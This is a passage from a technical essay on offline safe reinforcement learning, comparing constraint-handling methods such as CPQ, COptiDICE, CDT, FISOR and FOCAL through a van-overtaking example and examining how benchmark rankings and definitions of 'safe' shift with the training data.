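1. CPQ learns Q_c in the usual way but pushes up the estimated cost of actions unlike those in the data, until it exceeds the limit. To find such actions, CPQ trains a network to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions, and flags any action whose compressed form is unusual.
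2. It learns Q_r using only actions that pass the cost test. The target is r + γ·1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ]·Q_r(s′, a′), where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
3. It chooses the policy that maximises 1[Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ]·Q_r(s, a).

In the example, the three actions score 1, 2 and 0, so CPQ overtakes on the straight every time and reaches the optimum. It doesn't have to match how often the driver did this, as long as it treats the action as familiar enough. This is an advantage with safe but suboptimal data, where the best actions may be in the minority.

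The drawback is that the test is all or nothing. If CPQ estimates the cost of overtaking on the straight as 1.05 instead of 1, that action's score drops from 2 to 0. CPQ then always stays behind and earns 1.0, which is half the optimum and below the driver's 1.6. The same happens if the network wrongly flags the action as unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues attribute the below-limit costs in some of their experiments to this kind of false alarm.

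CPQ also can't balance a high-cost action with low-cost ones. If κ were 2, the best policy would overtake on the bend a third of the time and on the straight otherwise, for a reward of 2.67. CPQ would always choose the straight and leave half the allowance unused. It also relies on Xu and colleagues' assumption that rewards are not negative. If every action had a negative value, the forbidden actions would look best because CPQ scores them 0.

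"Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning" (2021) tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with the torque applied at the joints as the cost. Half the data for each robot came from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe policy with high rewards. The paper reports that CPQ earned higher rewards than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while meeting the cost limit. Further experiments varied the limit but kept the same half-and-half mixture, so the results don't show how CPQ would respond to data from one competent policy.

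### Reweighting the log

COptiDICE asks how often a better policy would be in each recorded situation and take each recorded action. Keswani and colleagues describe it as optimising this long-run distribution under a cost constraint. Write d^β(s, a) for the share of the log in state s with action a, as before, and w(s, a) for a weight on it. In outline, the method solves:

maximise Σ w·d^β·r − (a penalty for weights far from 1), subject to Σ w·d^β·c ≤ κ.

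The weights also have to be consistent with each other, because a van can't spend more time at a roundabout without spending more time on the roads that lead to it. The final policy imitates the reweighted log.

To reach the optimum in the example, COptiDICE needs weights of 0 for staying behind, 3.33 for the straight and 0 for the bend. A stronger penalty keeps the weights nearer 1. A quadratic penalty of suitable strength gives weights of 0.83, 1.11 and 1.67. The resulting policy is the same as the one from moving 0.1 of the driver's probability, and its reward is 1.83.

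COptiDICE cannot choose an action that the driver never took, because the action's share of the log is 0 and multiplying 0 by any weight gives 0. This protects the method from unfamiliar actions, but it also means that the method can gain little from a log with one action in each state. Rare actions cause a related problem. If the best action was taken on 10 of 1,000 trips, the method has to give it a weight of 100, and its estimate of the new policy's cost then depends on those 10 trips.

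The upper bound on cost that COptiDICE uses to guard against such errors also reduces reward somewhat. With a margin of 0.3 in the example, the estimated cost must stay at or below 0.7, and the best policy at that cost earns 1.7, only 0.1 more than the driver earned at the same cost. On a small log from a good driver, such a margin could rule out most of the possible improvement.

### Asking for an outcome

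CDT learns to predict the logged action from recent states and actions and from the reward and cost still to come. It doesn't estimate the value of actions it might take. In the example, the (reward, cost) labels are (1, 0) for staying behind, (2, 1) for the straight and (4, 4) for the bend. If the user asks for a reward of 2 at a cost of 1, CDT should choose the straight.

But the user has to know that a reward of 2 is attainable, and people usually ask for a high reward because they want as much as possible. A request for a reward of 4 at a cost of 1 matches the bend's reward and the straight's cost, but no recorded trip has both. Ordinary training doesn't determine which number will influence the policy more.

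To deal with this, Liu and colleagues copy the highest-reward trajectory within the cost limit and relabel the copy with the impossible request. Here they would copy the overtake on the straight and label the copy (4, 1), so that this request leads to the best safe action in the log.

"Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning" tests the parts of CDT separately on five simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 10. The full method's average normalised cost was 0.72. It was 1.54 without the relabelled copies and 4.42 for a standard transformer with only a cost label added.

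CDT also chooses its actions partly at random. When Liu and colleagues removed the randomness, the average cost rose to 4.55, although one task with a cost of 17.53 accounts for most of that. They suggest that randomness limits the damage when a policy wrongly prefers an unrecorded action, because the policy still chooses other actions some of the time. But randomness can do harm when the preferred action is right. If a policy overtakes on the straight 80% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two actions, its cost is 1.2, which is over the limit.

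During a trip, CDT subtracts the reward and cost received so far from its targets. If the allowance is 10 and the van has already incurred a cost of 8, CDT continues with a target of 2. The other methods described above choose actions from the current state alone, so they don't adjust for the cost already incurred unless the state includes it. This adjustment requires the van to measure cost as it drives.

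When the log comes from one competent driver, CDT's main difficulty is the lucky trips mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues assume that some policy can reliably reproduce any recorded trajectory, but if the driver's best trip was on an empty road, a request for high reward could lead CDT to imitate that trip in heavy traffic.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds value estimates to this kind of model. Its training objective combines imitation with a bonus for estimated reward and a penalty for estimated cost. When the policy runs, it chooses the highest-reward action among those whose estimated cost is under the limit. This should help it combine good parts of different trajectories, which plain imitation of whole trajectories does poorly. However, it also makes the policy depend on cost estimates, which CDT avoided.

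### Ruling out every violation

FISOR uses the feasibility value described earlier to switch between two objectives. In states where a policy can still avoid every future violation, FISOR maximises reward subject to never violating the constraint. In states where a violation is unavoidable, it minimises the worst future violation.

FISOR treats any cost above 0 as a violation. In the example, only staying behind avoids a violation, so FISOR earns a reward of 1.0 at a cost of 0. The cost limit κ doesn't appear in FISOR's objective, so changing it from 1 to 10 would not change the policy. This helps explain why FISOR was so cautious on the tempting datasets. It could also do worse than a careful driver, who gains some of his reward by accepting a small cost.

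FISOR learns its policy by imitating the recorded actions, using its value estimates to weight each one. The weight is exp(A/τ), where A estimates how much better the action is than the usual choice in that state, and τ controls how strongly the method favours better actions. If τ is 0.5 and the estimate of A is too high by 1, the action gets about 7.4 times the weight it should.

Keswani and colleagues show that if the errors in A follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, doubling their standard deviation from τ to 2τ increases the variance of the training update by a factor of about 630. In practice, researchers cap the weights, which prevents such a large increase but gives every action at the cap the same weight, however good it appears.

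FOCAL, the method Keswani and colleagues propose, keeps FISOR's division into feasible and infeasible states but removes the exponential weights. It starts from a recorded action a and trains the policy to produce a nearby action â that minimises:

- (distance from a to â)² − λ_r·Q_r(s, â) in feasible states, where λ_r controls how strongly it pursues reward
- (distance from a to â)² + λ_h·Q_h(s, â) in infeasible states, where Q_h estimates the worst future violation and λ_h controls how strongly it avoids one.

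Their bound on the variance of this update increases only fourfold when the standard deviation of the errors doubles. They also tested FOCAL with exponential weights on two tasks, without changing the rest of the method. The cost then exceeded the limit at several points during training, whereas with the original version it stayed below the limit.

FOCAL leaves out recorded actions that it estimates to be unsafe in feasible states. On the example log, it would therefore learn its policy from the 60% of trips in which the driver stayed behind. With continuous actions, it might improve slightly on those trips, for example by choosing a better following distance. But it would not learn to overtake on the straight, even though κ allows it.

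### How two errors affect each method

The methods also differ in which mistakes they can tolerate. This table gives the real reward and cost of idealised versions of five of them, which are not required to stay close to the driver's behaviour. In the last two columns, one cost in the log or in the method's estimates is wrong.

| Method | Correct costs | Bend's cost appears to be 2 | Straight's cost appears to be 1.1 |
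|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 1.60 / 0.70 | 1.60 / 0.70 | 1.60 / 0.70 |
| BC-Safe | 1.33 / 0.33 | 1.33 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Price on cost (BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag) | 2.00 / 1.00 | 2.50 / 2.00 | 1.91 / 0.91 |
| CPQ | 2.00 / 1.00 | 2.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| FISOR | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

BC-Safe and CPQ compare each action with the limit separately. The large error doesn't affect them because a cost of 2 is still over the limit, but the small error removes the best action. The small error has little effect on methods that weigh cost against reward, but the large one makes an average of safe and dangerous actions look acceptable.

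The log determines which weakness matters more. A careful driver provides few examples of dangerous actions, so large errors in their estimated cost are quite likely, and a method that averages costs is at more risk. If the driver is often close to the limit instead, small errors could make CPQ discard much of what he does well.

### Deleting the tempting trips

The experiment behind the CDT paper's measure of difficulty shows how much changing the data can matter when the method stays the same. Liu and colleagues took datasets for a running four-legged robot and a running drone, then deleted the trajectories that both exceeded the limit and earned more reward than those exactly at the limit. The behaviour policies that produced the data stayed the same.

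They then trained three methods that maximise reward without a cost constraint. These are the averages over the two tasks, with reward first, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, and normalised cost second.

| Method | Full data | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 72.6 / 3.58 | 72.6 / 0.97 |
| BCQ | 79.0 / 4.20 | 62.5 / 0.85 |
| BEAR | 66.6 / 1.08 | 58.7 / 0.28 |

All three averages fell below the limit, although BCQ exceeded it on the four-legged robot, with a cost of 1.19, and the Decision Transformer slightly exceeded it on the drone. Similarly, in the overtaking example, if the log contains no overtakes on the bend, a method that maximises reward among the recorded actions will overtake on the straight and be safe without using the cost limit.

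To test CDT's tolerance of false labels, the same team falsely labelled between 0.1% and 2% of the high-cost trajectories in the drone dataset as safe and rewarding. With clean data, CDT's normalised cost was 0.58. One version of CDT spread the relabelled copies over several trajectories near the best safe one, and its cost never exceeded 0.86. Another version deleted trajectories from sparse parts of the cost-reward plot, and its cost stayed below 1 until the share of false labels reached 2%, when it rose to 1.32. So CDT can tolerate some false labels if it doesn't depend too heavily on a single outstanding trajectory.

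### The survival instinct

A dataset can have an even stronger influence than this. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained ordinary offline methods with deliberately wrong rewards, which were all zero, random, or reversed in sign. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

Policies trained with wrong rewards still did well on many datasets. A hopping robot trained this way often moved forward better than the policy that had produced the data, and it stayed upright longer. In some cases it beat a policy trained with the true rewards.

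Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way the data were collected. Many offline methods are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to anything the data don't cover. A sufficiently pessimistic method therefore favours policies that stay in situations covered by the data for as long as possible, whatever the rewards. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that such a method approximately solves a constrained problem in which the cost is 1 wherever there are no data and 0 elsewhere.

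In the hopping data, a recording ends when the robot falls, so there is little data on what happens after a bad move. A robot that keeps to situations covered by the data therefore has to stay upright, which is also most of what it takes to get a good score.

The overtaking example shows the same effect if each trip contains many such decisions and a supervisor ends the trip after any overtake on the bend. Suppose all the rewards and costs in the log are set to zero. A pessimistic method will still avoid the bend, because the log doesn't show what happens after an overtake there. The zeroed data doesn't favour either of the other two actions. If the method chooses them equally often, it earns 1.5 per decision at a cost of 0.5, which is safe and nearly as good as the driver. With the true rewards, it would choose the straight and earn 2.0, so only 0.5 of that score comes from learning about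 reward.

The effect depends a lot on the dataset. On a running robot whose recordings all had the same length, policies trained with wrong rewards were mostly no better than the behaviour policy or a copy of it. On more varied data for the hopping and walking robots, policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true rewards, because there were many ways to stay within the data. Broader data therefore makes a method more dependent on correct rewards, which is another reason to use broad test data when the aim is to find out whether a method really optimises.

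Li and colleagues also apply the idea to safety. They prove that if a dataset covers only safe states, and some safe policy can remain within it, a sufficiently pessimistic method will rarely leave those states. To test this, they removed every transition with a cost from DSRL's Safety-Gymnasium data and trained two pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI, without a cost constraint. They report results comparable to those of the best specialised method on each task, with low costs except in the circle tasks, and describe the findings as preliminary.

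This seems to conflict with the tests of PROCO, where plain behaviour cloning was unsafe despite learning from violation-free data. Li and colleagues' theory allows for that result, because cloning only reproduces the next action and doesn't consider whether it leads to states the data covers. But LSPC, CAPS and FISOR also failed on most of those tasks, so using an offline RL method on such data doesn't guarantee safety. The method has to be pessimistic enough about where its actions lead. Even CQL, a well-known pessimistic method, failed almost completely on the walking robot in the experiments with wrong rewards.

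Li and colleagues propose measuring how much a dataset helps by dividing the best attainable reward by the gap between that reward and the worst result with wrong rewards. In the overtaking example, the best reward is 2.0. If the worst result is 1.5, the measure is 2.0 / 0.5 = 4, and if it is 0.4, the measure is 2.0 / 1.6 = 1.25. A high value means a method can get a good score on that dataset without using the rewards.

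They recommend training each method with wrong rewards as well as the true ones. The constraint could be checked in a similar way, by setting every recorded cost to zero and training the method again. On the careful driver's log, a pessimistic method would probably still stay under the limit of 10, because imitating him closely keeps the cost near 3. On the hasty driver's log, close imitation would keep the cost near 12, so the method would need the cost labels to get below the limit.

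## Whether rankings of methods survive a change of data

If methods ranked the same on every kind of data, it would hardly matter which dataset a researcher used to compare them. The van firm could pick the method that did best on DSRL and train it on its own driver's log. The best evidence on whether rankings hold comes from offline reinforcement learning without a cost limit, where researchers have trained the same methods on many datasets.

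### Scoring a log for quality and coverage

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* scores each dataset on the two properties described earlier, quality and coverage. Trajectory quality (TQ) is

TQ = (g − g_min) / (g_expert − g_min),

where g is the average return of the recorded trajectories, g_min is the average return of a random policy, and g_expert is that of the best policy that online training produced. State-action coverage (SACo) compares the number of distinct state-action pairs with that in a reference dataset, which is everything an online agent recorded while it was learning, on the assumption that no other dataset is more varied.

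Suppose random steering earns 20 per trip and the best policy earns 100. The careful driver averages 70, so his log has a TQ of 50/80, or 0.63. The hasty driver averages 95, so his log has a TQ of 0.94. TQ ignores cost, so the hasty driver's log scores much higher even though copying him breaks the limit. Coverage is also hard to measure for a van. Speed and steering vary continuously, so nearly every recorded state-action pair would be distinct whatever the driver did. The study's main experiments use only discrete actions, and it suggests estimating the spread of the data more directly when states and actions are continuous.

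The study created five kinds of dataset in each of six environments: random actions, expert actions, a mix of 80% random and 20% expert data, actions from an expert that acted at random a fifth of the time, and the full record of an agent's learning. It repeated this five times, for 150 datasets in total, and trained each of nine algorithms five times on every dataset.

As noted earlier, cloning needed high-quality data, while methods free to depart from the data, such as the standard online method DQN, needed data with high coverage. BCQ, CQL and CRR, which all keep the policy near the recorded behaviour, did well when either score was high or both were moderate. So cloning beats DQN on an expert's log but is of little use on a varied log of poor behaviour. The study concludes that average performance across datasets might not be enough for a fair comparison.

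Its scores are somewhat inflated because it tested each policy in the simulator at regular intervals during training and kept the best result. A method that did well for a while and then collapsed would still score highly, but a firm that can't test policies on the road wouldn't know when to stop training.

### When offline learning beats copying

The careful driver's log has fairly high quality and low coverage, so cloning should be a strong competitor. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, work out when a more elaborate method can still beat cloning. They use a constant C*, the largest ratio of how often the best policy visits a state-action pair to how often the log does. If the best policy produced the log, C* is 1. They also assume that a trajectory's total reward is at most 1, as in a task that the policy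 either completes or fails.

They then bound how far each method can fall short of the best policy. With S states, an effective trip length of H steps and N recorded steps, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

- behaviour cloning: (C* − 1)·H/2 + S·H/N
- pessimistic offline reinforcement learning: √(C*·S·H/N) + C*·S·H/N

Here are the two bounds for 50 states, trips of 100 steps and 100,000 recorded steps:

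| C* | Cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 1.01 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

A very small departure from perfect data changes which method has the better guarantee. More data wouldn't help cloning much in the second row, because 0.50 of its bound comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on N. The bounds are worst-case and omit constants, so the exact point where they cross means little. But they explain why cloning can be hard to beat on an expert driver's log and easy to beat on the log of a merely competent driver.

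For data from a perfect expert, Kumar and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method can do appreciably better than cloning. On near-expert data, offline methods that use rewards can do better than cloning when few states are critical. A state is critical if only a few of the actions available in it are good enough. On an empty dual carriageway, many speeds and lane positions are fine, and a method that uses rewards can settle on any of them, while cloning has to reproduce the driver's exact mixture. At a roundabout the choice matters much more, and the two approaches do about equally well, so the advantage disappears on a cliff path, where every step is critical.

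They tested this with CQL, the pessimistic method from the NeoRL comparison, on 11 expert datasets for mazes, robot arms and robot hands. With its ordinary settings, CQL had a higher success rate than cloning on one dataset, a lower one on nine and the same on one. After tuning that used only the recorded data, CQL did better on eight and worse on two. Several of these differences are well within the variation between training runs, but the overall ranking still reversed even though the data and the algorithm stayed the same.

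Changing the data had a larger effect. For three robot-arm tasks, they replaced the expert's log with a log of the same size from a noisy expert, which included failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

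CQL learned far more from the worse demonstrations because they showed what happens after a mistake and how to recover from it. A robot arm that drops a block does little harm, but the equivalent data for the van firm would be trips with driving errors. The firm would have to accept extra cost to collect them, and Kumar and colleagues' experiments don't include a cost.

### The evidence from 160,000 policies

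*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* covers a much wider range of data. The study trained 162,864 policies in nearly a million GPU-hours, using ten algorithms and 114 datasets, half of which have continuous actions. It usually tried about 200 settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset. A score of 0 matches a random policy and a score of 1 matches the average return in the dataset, so a method that scores above 1 beat the recorded behaviour.

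Tuning changed the order of the methods here too. On 49 datasets, the study first ran the original implementations with the published settings or the closest available ones. IQL, which learns values without evaluating unrecorded actions, ranked below BCQ. After tuning, IQL ranked above it. In a separate test of six algorithms on 25 environments, the average of the middle half of the scores rose from 0.47 with a software library's default settings to 0.93 with tuned ones. So even after extensive tuning, a typical result was slightly worse than the behaviour the method had learned from.

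ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, came first on the full set of 57 continuous-action datasets. To test how much the choice of datasets matters, the researchers drew 2,000 random subsets at each of several sizes and counted how often another method came first on both of their summary measures. This happened in 24.7% of subsets with 10 datasets, 20.8% with 15, 15.5% with 20, and about 10% with 25. By searching the subsets, they also found one with 10 datasets where Decision Transformer was clearly first, and one with 12 where BCQ was.

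These percentages probably understate the problem for a firm. Every subset came from the same collection that produced the full ranking, so some agreement is built in, whereas the van firm's log isn't in any benchmark. Safe reinforcement learning papers also often use few tasks, such as the 15 in Chemingui and colleagues' main tests of O3SRL.

The source of the data mattered as well. The researchers divided the 57 datasets by what had produced the trajectories, and a different method led in most groups:

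| Source of the data | Datasets | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
| Scripted controllers | 8 | BCQ |
| People | 7 | ACT |
| Reinforcement learning and a planner | 6 | ACT |
| Cloned policies | 4 | Decision Transformer |

To compare whole rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of methods in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. The average τ between sources was about 0.17. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so, ignoring ties, two sources agree on about 26 pairs and disagree on 19, on average. Tossing a coin for each pair would give agreement on about 22 or 23.

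Random groups of datasets of the same sizes had an average τ of about 0.26, which means they agreed on the order of roughly 28 pairs of methods. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from ranking ten methods on only four to eight datasets, and the source of the data accounts for a smaller part. A benchmark with few datasets gives an unreliable ranking even if all its data are of the same kind.

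Some of the change in rankings is predictable. The researchers trained a model to recommend three algorithms based on a dataset's properties, such as its source, typical episode length and spread of returns. They tested it on environments absent from its training data. Its three recommendations included the best algorithm for 63.2% of datasets, while the three best methods overall included it for 47.4%. The source and average episode length were the most informative properties. So a firm can benefit somewhat from looking for tests on data like its own, although the model's recommendations still left out the best algorithm for more than a third of datasets.

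The study measures only reward, so its scores don't show whether a policy was safe, and none of its ten algorithms has a cost limit. It does include Decision Transformer and BCQ, from which CDT and BCQ-Lag were developed, and the rankings of both changed a great deal across datasets. BCQ led on scripted data and on one family of maze tasks but did badly on Atari games. Having to estimate cost as well as reward would probably make such rankings less stable, but the study didn't test this.

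### Splitting DSRL's results by task

DSRL's 2023 results allow a rough check with costs. Liu and colleagues trained the same seven methods on every task, and the recorded behaviour was much safer on some tasks than on others. They don't report the split or any of the counts below, which are calculated here from their complete results table.

BC-All copies the whole log, so its cost roughly indicates whether the recorded behaviour met the limit. It exceeds the limit on all nine MetaDrive tasks, so the analysis leaves them out for lack of contrast. In the other two simulators, BC-All is within the limit on seven tasks and over it on 22. The results for those seven follow, with normalised reward first and normalised cost second. Each name gives the robot, the task and any difficulty level.

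| Task | BCQ-Lag | CDT | BC-Safe | BC-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.47 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 1.21 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.33 |
| CarPush1 | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.40 | 0.14 / 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 |
| CarPush2 | 0.15 / 1.38 | 0.19 / 1.30 | 0.05 / 0.45 | 0.14 / 0.90 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.71 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 1.12 | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.95 |
| PointPush1 | 0.33 / 0.86 | 0.24 / 0.48 | 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.19 / 0.61 |
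| PointPush2 | 0.23 / 0.99 | 0.21 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.18 / 0.91 |
| CarRun | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.99 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.33 |

BCQ-Lag meets the limit on six of these tasks and CDT on four. On the other 22, BCQ-Lag meets it on one and CDT on ten. This table shows the number of tasks on which each of the seven methods is safe:

| Method | BC-All safe (7 tasks) | BC-All unsafe (22 tasks) |
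|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 7 | 0 |
| BC-Safe | 7 | 16 |
| BCQ-Lag | 6 | 1 |
| CDT | 4 | 10 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 4 |
| BEAR-Lag | 3 | 2 |
| CPQ | 3 | 8 |

BC-All's row follows from how the tasks are split. Among the other six methods, BCQ-Lag ranks second on the seven tasks in the left column and last on the 22 in the right column. It has the highest reward of any safe method on four of the seven tasks, but on the 22 its best result is a tie for first on one task. CDT wins eight of the 22 outright.

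Averages, the usual summary, hide this. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), which introduces another method and tests it on DSRL, correctly reports that BC-All, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE on average fail to learn safe policies in any of the three simulators. But a firm whose log resembled the seven tasks would have been wrong to reject BCQ-Lag because of those averages.

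The ranking of the two kinds of cloning also reverses. Both are safe, but BC-Safe gets less reward than BC-All on all seven tasks. Removing the high-cost trajectories therefore reduced reward and wasn't needed to meet the cost limit. On CarPush2, BC-All has the highest reward of any safe method.

### How much of the reversal is real?

BCQ-Lag's lead over CDT on the seven tasks is fragile. It comes from only two tasks, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, where BCQ-Lag is safe and CDT is not. If the methods were equally safe, one or the other would be ahead on both such tasks half the time. BCQ-Lag's cost is also just under the limit of 1 on PointGoal1 (0.98) and PointPush2 (0.99). If both costs had been slightly over 1, each method would have been safe on four tasks.

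The averages, however, give little evidence that BCQ-Lag is better than CDT on the seven tasks where copying is safe. BCQ-Lag has an average reward of 0.44 and an average cost of 0.80 on those tasks, about level with CDT's 0.47 and 0.83. CDT's large advantage in safety appears only on the other 22 tasks, where its average cost is 1.12 and BCQ-Lag's is 4.02.

Averaging over the three limits also hides some failures. BC-All doesn't use the limit, so its expected cost is the same at all three and can be calculated from the average. On PointGoal1, an average of 0.95 over limits of 20, 40 and 80 means an actual cost of about 33, well over the strictest limit. BC-All meets the strictest limit on only three of the seven tasks, CarGoal1, CarPush1 and CarRun. BCQ-Lag's average is below 1 on all three of those tasks and CDT's is below 1 on two, but their policies depend on the limit, so their cost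 at each limit can't be calculated from the average.

This split was also chosen after the results were known, and someone looking for a reversal could try many dividing lines. This reversal, at least, doesn't depend much on exactly where the line falls. BC-All's cost is 1.05 on both PointButton1 and CarGoal2, so a slightly looser line would add them to the first group. BCQ-Lag and CDT are both unsafe on those two tasks, so BCQ-Lag would still be ahead, safe on six of the nine tasks to CDT's four. Each result also comes from only three training seeds, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between them.

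The most serious objection is that the tasks differ in more than their data. Six of the seven are goal and push tasks, where the lucky starts described earlier are common. A method that imitates outcomes, as CDT does, may learn from a lucky trajectory that high reward is compatible with low cost. So perhaps the random starts, rather than the safety of the recorded behaviour, explain why CDT does worse on these tasks.

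Splitting the same 29 tasks by type supports this suspicion. Liu and colleagues single out the goal, button and push tasks as highly random. BCQ-Lag is safe on five of those 12 tasks and CDT on three, while on the remaining 17, BCQ-Lag is safe on two and CDT on 11. This split ignores whether BC-All is safe, yet the leading method changes between the groups in much the same way. The table alone can't show which explanation is right.

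Comparing two levels of the same task helps a little, because both levels have random starts. In both goal tasks, BC-All is safe at level 1 and unsafe at level 2.

| Robot | BCQ-Lag's cost, level 1 → 2 | CDT's cost, level 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.78 → 1.44 | 1.21 → 1.25 |
| Point | 0.98 → 3.18 | 1.12 → 1.34 |

With both robots, BCQ-Lag has a lower cost than CDT at level 1 and a higher cost at level 2, while CDT's cost hardly changes between levels. One would expect this if BCQ-Lag inherits the cost of the behaviour it stays close to. But level 2 is also a harder task, and two pairs of tasks are very little evidence.

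Even if the safety of the data explains the pattern, the seven tasks aren't a close match for a log from one competent driver, because their data are broad mixtures that went through the density filter. BC-All's reward is at most 0.22 on the four push tasks, so the recorded behaviour there was safe but may not have been very good. On CarRun its reward is 0.97, which leaves almost nothing to improve.

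### The missing experiment

Some experiments change the data while keeping the task fixed. The tests on tempting data showed that this change can make a safe method unsafe. They are less informative about rankings, because comparing rankings requires keeping everything else the same too. Yao and colleagues compared methods on full, tempting, conservative and hybrid datasets, but they set different cost limits for different datasets, so if two methods change places between datasets, the limit could be the reason.

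Keswani and colleagues made DSRL's data safer by keeping only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost in each task. They couldn't use only zero-cost trajectories, because those make up less than 3% of the datasets. Their method, FOCAL, stayed within the cost limit on every task they evaluated, though its reward was generally lower than with the full data. This is useful evidence about FOCAL, but it doesn't show whether FOCAL would rank differently against other methods on the safer data.

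Evidence from tasks with safety costs suggests that the training data can change whether a method is safe, and that a method that performs very poorly on average can be acceptable where the recorded behaviour was already safe. Rankings plausibly change too, since they often do when only reward matters. But there is no clean demonstration that two safe reinforcement learning methods swap ranks on the same task and cost limit because data from a competent policy replaced a broad mixture.

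Seo and colleagues have already made most of what such an experiment needs. They trained their safe policies with PPO-Lag, an online method with a cost limit, and their unsafe ones with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. For medium performance, they chose policies that earned about half the reward of the corresponding near-optimal one. In two of their six tasks, a point robot follows a circle, and in the other four, a robot runs or walks. Lucky starts should matter less here because there are no goal, button or push tasks.

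With the standard DSRL data, BC-All reaches between 3.7 and 13.1 times the limit on all six tasks. Copying data from a safe-medium policy should be much safer on the same tasks. A researcher could train BCQ-Lag and CDT on both kinds of data, with the same limit and number of trajectories. With the DSRL data, BCQ-Lag is safe on one of the six tasks and CDT on five. If BCQ-Lag caught up on the safe-medium data, the recorded behaviour would be the likely reason for the gap. If it stayed far behind, the pattern in the 2023 results would probably owe more to the tasks.

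## When a learned policy can be said to satisfy the constraint

Comparing BCQ-Lag with CDT on safer data would require deciding whether each policy is safe. Researchers use "safe" to mean at least four different things, and a policy can be safe in one sense but not another.

### Four meanings of "safe"

As before, C(τ) is the total cost of an episode and κ is the cost limit. The four claims are:

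- The average cost is within the limit: E[C(τ)] ≤ κ.
- Most episodes are within the limit: Pr(C(τ) ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − α, where α is the share of episodes that may exceed it.
- No step of any episode breaks the rule: c_t = 0 for every step t, where c_t is the cost at that step.
- The average cost is within the limit with a stated confidence: Pr(E[C(τ)] ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of error. The outer probability is over the data, since a different log would have produced a different policy.

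Here is how four policies for the van would do with a limit of 10.

| Cost per trip | Average cost | Trips within the limit | Free of violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9 | 9 | 100% | No |
| 0 or 18, equally often | 9 | 50% | No |
| 0 on 95% of trips, 300 on the rest | 15 | 95% | No |
| Always 0 | 0 | 100% | Yes |

The average cost gives only a weak guarantee about individual trips. Because costs can't be negative, the share of trips that reach the limit is at most the average cost divided by the limit. With a limit of 10, an average of 3 guarantees only that no more than 30% of trips reach it. For this bound to guarantee that at least 95% of trips stay below the limit, the average would have to be 0.5 or less.

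If the cost is 1 for a violation that ends the episode and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of failure. Berducci and Grosu define cost this way because it makes the limit easier to choose. They also discount later costs, which loosens the limit somewhat. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as 0.37, so a limit of 0.01 would allow such a crash in 2.7% of episodes.

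### Which claim each method makes

B2R and O3SRL, both from 2025, aim to keep the average cost within the limit, and their published results use the same standard. Yang and colleagues also define a feasible LexiSafe policy by its average cost, but their theorem guarantees, with a stated confidence, only that the average cost is at most the limit κ plus an error term. The amount of data needed to keep that term below ε scales as T⁴/ε², where T = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective episode length.

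The theorem also discounts later costs, whereas the benchmark counts every cost in full. A policy that incurs a cost of 0.02 per step for 1,000 steps has a total cost of 20, but a discounted cost of only about 2 when γ is 0.99. With a limit of 10, the policy would violate the constraint on total cost but satisfy it on discounted cost.

FISOR, PROCO and FOCAL are designed to prevent violations at every step, but researchers usually score them on average cost. Keswani and colleagues say they score FOCAL this way to compare it with other methods. On one task, CarGoal1, FOCAL's normalised cost is 0.80 at a limit of 10, which satisfies the limit but still means an average cost of 8 per episode. Keswani and colleagues also say that screening out actions that look unsafe reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them.

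The share of episodes that stay within the limit gets the least attention, and the standard benchmark tables don't show it. Galesloot and colleagues' 2026 shield comes closest to controlling it, since it limits the probability that an episode enters an unsafe state.

### Averaging over limits

Suppose a method has normalised costs of 1.8, 0.7 and 0.35 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.95, so the method counts as safe under the standard protocol. Its actual costs are 18, 14 and 14, so it exceeds the strictest limit by 80%.

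A method can pass without responding to the limit, as BC-All did on PointGoal1. If its cost is the same at every limit, it passes with a cost of up to 17.1 when the limits are 10, 20 and 40, and up to 34.3 when they are 20, 40 and 80.

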